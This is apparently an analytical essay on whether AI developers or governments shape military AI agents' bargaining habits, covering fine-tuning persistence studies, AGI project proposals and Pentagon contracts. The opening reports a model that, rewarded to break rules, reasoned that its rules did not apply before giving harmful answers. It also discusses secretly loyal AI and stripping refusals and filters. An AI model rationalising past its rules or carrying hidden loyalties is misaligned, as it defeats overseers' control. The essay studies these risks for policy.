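Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a harsher kind of opposition. They trained a model to follow five rules, then rewarded it for breaking one of them. The earlier training slowed one of the two bad behaviors they rewarded but prevented neither. It did have some lasting effect, as the model still cheated less than the original on tasks unlike those in the later training. But when the model trained on the rules gave harmful answers, it first argued in its written reasoning that the rules did not apply in 92 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the original model. An agent trained to follow a bargaining rule might likewise still cite the rule but find a reason to exempt the threat it is about to make.

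Part of the explanation may be that behavior added late in training is easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models return quickly toward their pretraining behavior when someone trains them against their post-training. This suggests that habits from pretraining could be more durable than the safety habits that companies add at the end.

Some model behavior resists change by an authorized customer. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested how often small models changed their decisions to remove or allow online posts when those decisions conflicted with new rules. One model changed 69.4 percent of the conflicting decisions when told to be more permissive about medical claims, but only 10.2 percent when told to be stricter. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 45.2 percent, but in several other cases it made the models less obedient to the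 new policy, though some of those cases had too little training data. The paper calls this behavior "selectively sticky." It is a poor safeguard because nobody knows in advance which habits will stick, and a ministry might have as much trouble removing a reckless bargaining habit as a careful one.

These experiments suggest that developers' influence would last if a customer were indifferent to it, but not if the customer were determined to oppose it. All the models tested were well behind today's best, and the influence may be more or less durable in stronger models.

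### Designs adopted before a takeover

The timing argument is that designs, tests and standards adopted while companies are in charge may outlast a change of control, because a ministry that could replace them might not bother. Work with companies now could therefore be useful even if their independence is short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar case about the institutions that a national project would inherit, such as safety teams, model evaluations and commitments to stop at certain warning signs. It recommends improving them now so that the project inherits better ones.

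Plans for such a project already borrow from AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical staff report on a model's abilities each time its effective computing power grows by a set factor. It cites as precedent the companies' safety policies, in which OpenAI used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. Those policies leave many of their danger thresholds undefined, so a project that copied them would copy the gaps. Government planners could also adopt a good test for reckless threats if companies had one, but none of the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse describes seems to include one.

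A hurried takeover would probably preserve more of the developer's influence over AI design than a planned one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that if a private company came close to building AGI first, its government would step in and hastily set up a project. Officials would have little time to rebuild training from scratch, so they would keep the model, the staff and most of the test suite, at least at first.

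How long a design lasted after that would depend on its type. A ministry would have a selfish reason to keep a negotiating procedure that most other agents also used, but any general who thought a threat would work would have a reason to remove a rule against threats.

### The customer can order a different version

The best objection to the developers' view is that a government could order a version of the model with different bargaining habits, if its contract allows. The Baines experiment suggests that a small amount of new training could be enough to change those habits. The companies' expertise could make this easier, because the engineers who know best how to make an agent avoid needless conflict also know best how to remove that tendency. They could do so for a paying customer without changing the commercial model.

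A customer can override a developer's design choices only if it wants something different and knows how to ask for it. A navy that has never thought about how its agents should divide a disputed fishing ground will probably take the default, while one that has lost a simulated standoff because its agent gave way too early will ask for a tougher agent. Developers would therefore keep the most influence over situations that nobody in the ministry has thought about yet, some of which may be dangerous, and the least where officers have studied the problem and concluded that firmness works. A company could refuse the order, but only if it is willing to lose the customer, which no training method can guarantee.

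### What states could add

If states will end up controlling AI design anyway, they may be able to do some things better than companies. Companies can agree with each other on designs, but they cannot bind their countries or inspect foreign military sites. A treaty can provide for both. A government can also better protect a model from theft. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels that RAND researchers had defined, and only the top two are meant to stop other states. Theft matters for conflict between AI systems because a thief can retrain the model, and careful bargaining habits would be among the first things removed if they hindered the thief.

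State control would also reduce the number of parties. Suppose five American and five Chinese developers each build agents with their own bargaining rules. That makes 45 pairs of developers whose agents might clash. If each government merges its developers into one national project, only one pair remains, and two negotiating teams could in principle settle how their systems deal with each other.

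But the 25 pairs that cross the border were always more worrying than the 20 that don't, because courts and police can restrain two companies in the same country. Those 25 pairs have become one, with an army on each side. A single national project therefore removes rivalry at home but leaves the foreign rival in place, possibly more frightened than before. An international project could also end the rivalry between its members' AI systems, by giving the members the kind of joint system that Torges finds appealing.

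### A first project led by several governments

Forethought's case for such a project begins with the point that the builders of AGI have to decide which written principles to train it on. Whoever makes the final decision controls how the AI behaves. Forethought then considers an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to systems far beyond human ability. If this happened quickly enough, the first project could disarm every other military power and become, in effect, a world government.

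In this scenario, Forethought prefers a government to a company, because company boards aren't designed to hold political power and a chief executive could become a dictator. It prefers several governments to one, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It recommends that the arrangement be temporary, with fixed voting shares. It also recommends giving countries outside the project major benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, because otherwise those countries might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack.

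Forethought holds these conclusions weakly. It argues only that the world-government scenario makes each feature more desirable, and leaves the overall judgment open. Its argument is also in tension with its concessions that a private company is the least likely candidate to become a world government, since its own state can rein it in, and that a group of governments would be harder for outsiders to check than a single one. A multilateral project might be better governed internally but alarm outsiders more.

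MacAskill's proposal turns these preferences into a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, all of whom could shut down the data centers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the United States would run the project from day to day, and the others would have real influence over only a few decisions.

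One of those decisions, setting limits on the AI's written principles by a two-thirds vote, would matter directly for conflict between AI systems. MacAskill's example of such a limit is a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, but a rule limiting threats or commitments would also qualify.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, the other eight founders 15 percent together, and later members most or all of the rest. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone and block any major decision. To pass a major decision, it would need almost 15 more percentage points, about as many as the other founders hold together. MacAskill also suggests requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five of the other eight would have to vote with the United States. This second requirement could be the more important one, because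 if shares carried no votes until someone bought them, the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes and could meet the first requirement alone.

Under this arrangement, researchers who want conflict-avoiding agents could take their case to the Dutch, Japanese or Canadian government as well as the American one. If amendments also needed a two-thirds vote and the agreement of most founders, the United States could not drop a limit on its own once the members had adopted it. But it could veto any proposal.

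It is hard to see how the project would come about. MacAskill lists reasons for the United States to join, such as shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten it, from withholding chip-making machines to striking data centers, so an institution meant to reduce conflict might begin with an exchange of ultimatums. MacAskill thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, since the demands on the United States would be modest. MacAskill only tentatively favored the project at first and has since grown more hesitant, giving more weight to the chance that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

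Belfield proposes a looser arrangement, a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which a private contractor builds for a group of allied states under American leadership. Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
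| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding hostile races, war and misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgments and don't show how large the differences are. Still, a national project ranks last, behind even private companies, on all three properties that bear most directly on war and abuse of power. Belfield's reason is that other states would fear its use against them and might respond by racing or threatening force.

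Developing AI jointly with allies could ease a rival's fear of a surprise attack, because such an attack is hard to plan when several governments have to know about it. A joint project also produces documents that a secret national one might not, such as risk assessments that partners need to see before a training run. The members could show edited versions to the rival, which would reduce the private information that can lead to war if the rival believed them.

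Allies would probably have less say than under MacAskill's treaty. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting them, so they could mainly complain or leave. Belfield also considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. This limits what one joint system can achieve, since the countries sharing it would be those least likely to go to war with each other. The dispute with China would remain, and the Chinese government would face one large coalition instead of several companies.

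### Halting, and the rules of a central project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide, gives a different reason why centralization might help. It says that if a US national project had already absorbed the domestic developers, slowing or stopping American work might be simpler because fewer developers would have to coordinate. The project could also switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

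A halt would help with conflict too, by giving negotiators time to settle how AI systems should deal with each other before the systems become too capable to correct. But the institute strongly opposes a national project. It rates the risk of war as high under such a project but medium under light regulation of private companies. It would be strange to accept a higher risk of war mainly to make a later halt easier, unless the halt was very likely to follow. A project created to beat China would also have powerful supporters with a reason to keep it running.

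If a central project is coming anyway, someone will write its rules, and this could be a new point of influence. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise, and sets out seven safety features that a US government project could adopt. Several of them would give cautious people real power:

- Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority over key decisions, such as training new models. A model could pass certain checkpoints only with a supermajority of the board.
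- Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run for a short time, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
- A geopolitics division would track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as a theft of the model or a threat of military action.
- A separate team would develop ways to verify international agreements on AI.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. None of the seven features specifically addresses how AI agents bargain, but safety cases could easily cover it. For instance, the board could demand evidence that an agent consults its overseers before committing to a threat, and that it settles with unfamiliar agents in realistic tests. A single project could apply this standard without worrying that a less careful American company would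 win customers by ignoring it, though foreign competition would still create pressure to relax the standard.

The opportunity could be brief, because much of the discussion would be secret once the project exists. Before then, the public can debate its rules, and a researcher can send a draft to a congressional committee. This is the timing argument applied to a government charter instead of a company's model.

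### Racing, theft and concentrated power

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the case for centralization and provide the best objection to it. They compare one Western project with several on three counts, and they can't tell which would be better on two of them.

A merger would remove competition between Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it. Some of that competition is useful because companies check each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might widen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the critical stage. But the Chinese government might pool its own chips in response, and American leaders might find it politically difficult to slow a project they had justified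 as a race against China.

The effect on information security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies would attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small projects combined. Governments could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

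The third issue is concentrated power, which Hadshar and Davidson are more confident a single project would make worse. The project would have no domestic rival with the expertise to expose abuses and no commercial pressure to share its best systems. A small group could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to them, which increases the risk of a coup. Market mechanisms and oversight boards might help, but leaders could reverse them because they would depend on policy rather than competition. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. The safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes have the same weakness, since a board's legal authority would do little if the people who control the AI can defy it.

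Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they call this guess very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, or if China cannot keep up with a merged American effort. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and a reader who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for more control.

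Their analysis covers the risks of AGI in general but not much about how AI systems bargain with each other, which concentrated power also affects. When a few people control the strongest agents, fewer people have to be persuaded to adopt a careful design, but fewer can object to a war. If those few want the war even on reflection, the conflict is endorsed, and better agent design would do little to prevent it.

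Parts of the objection are weaker against an international project. If several governments each had a real vote, a separate part of the model and their own shutdown switch, they could restrain each other in ways that a single president's advisers could not. But an allied project could still provoke China, and it would be an even larger target for spies.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters much more than whether there is one project or several. They suggest one version in which the central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and would share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. If dispositions from pretraining survive fine-tuning as well as the more encouraging experiments suggest, the central project's choices about how models bargain, including any mistakes,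 would carry over into every company's agents, except where a company deliberately trained against them.

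## What defense contracts since 2024 let governments decide

Defense contracts are the best evidence so far of which decisions governments take over in military AI. A contract can limit what the military does with a model. It can also set terms on agent design, such as how readily the model refuses and who may retrain it or change it after delivery. Public debate since 2024 has mostly been about limits on use, such as whether the US military may use a model to monitor Americans or fire weapons. Design terms have attracted less attention, partly because the government redacted much of the contract text before releasing it.

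### From Project Maven to classified networks

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The company then ruled out building AI for weapons. The program continued without Google, and the data company Palantir now supplies a Maven toolkit that can run other companies' models.

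AI companies later relaxed their own rules. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policies in January 2024 and was reported a week later to be working on software for the Pentagon (Fortune, 2024). Google dropped its ban in 2025. That July, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the four were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for national security, but that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The Pentagon also did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four models beforehand.

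The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used the portal and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. These numbers are a poor guide to the role of AI in military disputes, because the portal handles only unclassified information and agents doing routine work, such as filling in travel forms, will rarely be involved in a dispute.

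The classified networks matter more for conflict. Until February 2026, Claude was the only one of these models available on them, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI and OpenAI signed agreements for classified use that month, and Google followed in late April. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. One of the two network levels involved holds information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and the other holds more sensitive material.

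Similar arrangements in other democracies are harder to document. The journalist Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, but the terms are not public.

### What the companies agreed to build

Most of what outsiders know about the American contracts comes from documents the government released in a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the four agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has published the pages.

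Under the 2025 agreements, the companies were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for purposes ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. These prototypes became the basis for the AI tools that now run on the classified networks. A prototype agreement leaves many design choices open. The company's engineers make most of those choices, but the customer is present during this work and can ask for changes before the system is final.

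All four agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. This could give a developer reports that outside researchers lack, such as how its agents behaved in military exercises. But the developer could learn mainly what officers dislike. If most of the complaints are about slowness and refusals, the company will train its next model to be faster and more compliant. An agent's failure to reach a settlement may go unreported because nobody noticed that one was available.

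Under an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI's engineers help government employees install and use the company's system, and can work at "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components," where officers plan and run operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that the companies were far more involved in the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set.

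Working closely together does not by itself show whether the developer or the military gets its way. An engineer at a military headquarters may be the best person to explain why an AI agent should check with its commanders before issuing a threat, but the same engineer can also remove that check on request, perhaps by editing a few lines of instructions.

The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. Biddle reports that the papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This difference may mean little, because the only contract for classified networks that the government had released by then was OpenAI's.

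### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One released document, a version of amendment P00003 to OpenAI's contract, deals directly with how a model behaves. It required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets." According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the document defines these as models that are built for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates." A separate form, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

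A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help The Intercept's reporters rank targets for drone strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something milder, since a commercial model with strict safeguards might decline to summarize an intelligence report about a bombing, and any defense ministry would want that fixed. The paper does not list the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

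OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the file appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released files is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the file was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the file was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, then said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

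If OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6 and a later amendment had replaced it, Bliss's denial would still be true but Evans's would be false. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, which might settle the matter, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the clause ever took effect. The Intercept discloses in its reporting that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

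Whether or not OpenAI accepted the clause, the Pentagon asked for a model that behaves differently, as well as for permission to use the existing one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already said that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars," according to Air University. If OpenAI's account is right, a frontier developer rejected a design demand and still got its contract for classified work, which supports the view that companies keep some bargaining power. If the clause did take effect, the government changed the design of a military model by adding one line to a list of deliverables.

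Companies may also loosen their models' guardrails without a clause like this one. When OpenAI publicly explained its February contract, it said that other AI laboratories had reduced or removed guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies instead. In such cases the developer still makes the design choice, but does so to suit the customer.

Most design features for reducing conflict between AI systems help only when the overseers would prefer a settlement. Refusals can hinder a conflict even when commanders want it, for example when an agent declines to draft an ultimatum. Reducing refusals would therefore remove one of the few features that could slow a war that commanders endorse, although the obstacle is weak because an officer can write the ultimatum by hand. It would not necessarily make an agent worse at finding a deal, because willingness to obey and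 skill at bargaining are separate.

### How the lawful-use terms compare

In a January 2026 memorandum quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth ordered lawful-use terms in contracts and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." OpenAI, Google and xAI have accepted such terms in some form. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, while Google's terms are known mainly from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Very little about xAI's contract is public except that the company accepted "all lawful use."

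The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) are less strict than the company's summary of them. OpenAI says its three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, so the limit rests largely on Pentagon policy, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

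OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the published excerpt, however, a date appears only beside the directive's rules on testing, not in the sentence about human control. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

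OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The argument is good when a drone has lost its connection, but weaker when a weapon stays online or when an agent sends instructions to weapons from a data center.

US law allows agencies to buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and AI could turn such purchases into mass surveillance, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). On March 2, OpenAI tightened its terms with wording that covers purchased data but prohibits only intentional or deliberate surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's service.

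Google's reported terms give the company less control. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google and the Pentagon agreed the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the limits were "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

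| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Should not be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
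| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google helps to adjust them on request | Not public |
| Company's check on use | Its own classifiers and cleared staff, and a right to end the contract if the government breaks its terms | No veto over lawful decisions | Not public |

The row on safety filters concerns agent design most directly. OpenAI's "safety stack" includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that detect forbidden uses. Filters like these are part of the software around a model, so changing them does not change what the model has learned. For example, if a filter blocked a military negotiating agent's threats of violence, Google would have to help loosen the filter if the government asked, and the threats would then get through. The agent's tendency to make threats would still depend on its training.

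A company with a broad contract can still decline to build a particular agent, even where it can't object to how the military uses the models it has already supplied. In February 2026, two months before it signed the classified agreement, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

Congress knows little more about these contracts than the public does. In July, Senator Warren complained that the department had given no details of the eight May agreements except that they allow lawful use on classified systems. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's May 1 terms were the same as its February terms.

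### Weights, customized models and updates

OpenAI seems to keep the power to retrain its models under its contract, since it runs the safety stack in the cloud and says it will not supply models without safety training. But the company's account of the contract does not mention model weights, and a model could keep most of its safety training and still refuse fewer military requests.

Two of the May suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, offer the Pentagon a way around this. They make open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. The Pentagon could retrain an open model without asking its maker, although Reflection had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote in July. The June memorandum also allows agencies to customize models or develop their own where a commercial product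 does not suit the mission. It calls for AI that is "steerable," which it defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives. That definition covers training as well as permitted use.

A draft for civilian agencies separates use from design more explicitly than any defense contract made public so far. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, proposed it in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that an AI system "must not refuse" a government request because of its maker's discretionary policies, but that the company does not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A company could comply by switching off a filter or changing the system's instructions, and presumably would not have to remove any refusals that remained in the weights.

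Under the March draft, the government would own any version of a model that a company fine-tuned for it, and the company would keep the original. The company could not use the customized version for anyone else and would have to delete it when the contract ended. If engineers trained a negotiating agent for a government department and it settled far more disputes than the standard model, they might not be able to use that improvement in their commercial product. The agency has since revised the draft, and the new text narrows the government's license to use the underlying model, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Neither version governs the Pentagon's contracts, but the March draft shows that officials had considered model design and had chosen to leave the base model to the company, at least for civilian agencies.

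The June memorandum sets stricter rules for changes to military and intelligence systems after delivery. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they may grant waivers for up to a year.

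The military's reason is understandable, since commanders don't want a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a battle. But the rule also applies to repairs. If a developer discovered that its model escalates whenever an opponent bluffs, and trained a new version that waits and asks its commanders first, officials would decide whether to accept it. They might welcome the fix, or they might regard the slower agent as a degraded one.

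The rule is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says it can run and update its own classifiers, so it could add one that prevents the military from using the system for a category of requests. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI still has "full discretion" over its safety stack after the memorandum.

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for deploying new models as a main criterion for buying AI. This deadline could work in the developers' favor. If the Pentagon replaces its models each time a company releases a better one, improvements in the commercial version will reach the military too. An upgrade could also change how a model handles threats, for better or worse, and an official who approved it for its speed or accuracy might never notice.

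### What a developer can know about classified use

Claude's role in the 2026 war with Iran shows how little a developer may learn about a model's use after delivery. Claude reached the Maven toolkit because Anthropic had integrated it with the technology of Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said US forces were using Claude in the war. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for purposes including "target identification," even though Hegseth had banned it.

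An American strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part, and he did not know. No public finding has established whether they did.

Anthropic trained the model in this system, Palantir built the platform around it, and military staff decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. An error could start at any of these points, and Anthropic might be unable to tell where even if it saw the model's output. Amodei's answer does not show why the company lacked the information. It may have had no access to the records, or people with access may not have been free to tell its chief executive.

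OpenAI's arrangement should reveal more, since OpenAI runs its own classifiers and has cleared staff involved. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier can probably detect a request to rank targets, but it can't easily be used to determine whether an officer checked the list afterwards, whether the strike was lawful or whether the opponent had just offered a truce. Cleared staff may know some of this, but they can't share classified information with uncleared colleagues, who may include many of the people who train the next model.

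This matters for bargaining because developers improve agents by studying their failures. If a military agent mistook a bluff for a real threat and recommended an attack, the record of that exchange would be among the most valuable evidence about AI conflict. Under most of these contracts, the developer has no evident right to see that record. The information-sharing provisions of 2025 might allow the Pentagon to share it, but nothing made public shows that it must.

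### How much of the design has passed to the state

The US government has obtained most of what it wanted from OpenAI, Google and xAI on permitted use, but it has gained more limited influence over design. Google must help loosen filters on request, and the June memorandum gives agencies a say in material changes to systems already in service. Agencies may also customize models or build their own. None of the published terms lets officials dictate how a company trains its main commercial model, and that training probably produces most of an agent's bargaining habits.

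Neither OpenAI's published terms nor the reported clauses of Google's contract cover how an agent bargains, makes threats or keeps commitments. Developers therefore still make these choices for most military agents, but they do so because the government has not asked for anything different, and no known contract protects them if it does. Early influence over developers should matter most in this situation. If later changes need government approval, a model will tend to keep the habits it had on delivery, careful or reckless, at least until the next model replaces it.

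The dispute over refusal rates shows how fast this could change. The Pentagon asked for a different disposition in one line, and it could ask for a model that negotiates harder in another. OpenAI says it rejected the line about refusals. A company might find it harder to reject a line about negotiation, because its users and employees would be less likely to notice it.

The government also controls at least as much as the published terms show, and possibly more. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex, most of the May agreements remain secret, and the text on Mission Models in OpenAI's February contract is still redacted. Officials could have made many decisions about agent design in those documents, and the companies that signed them may not be allowed to disclose them.

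## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Of the four companies that signed Pentagon agreements in July 2025, only Anthropic refused lawful-use terms. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. The dispute is the best available test of what a developer loses by refusing, and of whether the law protects its continuing influence over a model the military relies on.

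### Two limits and a deadline

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had looser rules than the commercial version, and agencies could use it to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. Throughout, Anthropic banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch the strike by itself. The Pentagon showed no sign of regarding these bans as a danger, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

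In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance because AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address." A better model might resolve only the first objection.

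A separate incident made the talks harder. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Pentagon learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, later wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

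On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

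### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Willful disobedience is a crime. But the regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale.

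The government could therefore probably have made Anthropic keep supplying Claude Gov and serve the Pentagon first. It is less clear whether the government could have demanded the same model without the two bans. Anthropic could have argued that the bans were part of its regular terms of sale, and the government could have replied that a supplier can't use its terms to control military operations. Removing the bans would have taken almost no engineering, because in Claude Gov they were only contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

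An order to retrain Claude, for example to make it more willing to select targets, would have had the weakest legal basis. The government would have been demanding a product that Anthropic did not sell and telling its engineers how to build it. Unwilling engineers could also have done the work badly in ways that would be hard to prove. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has decided what it would have allowed.

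### The order and the two designations

On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider boycott.

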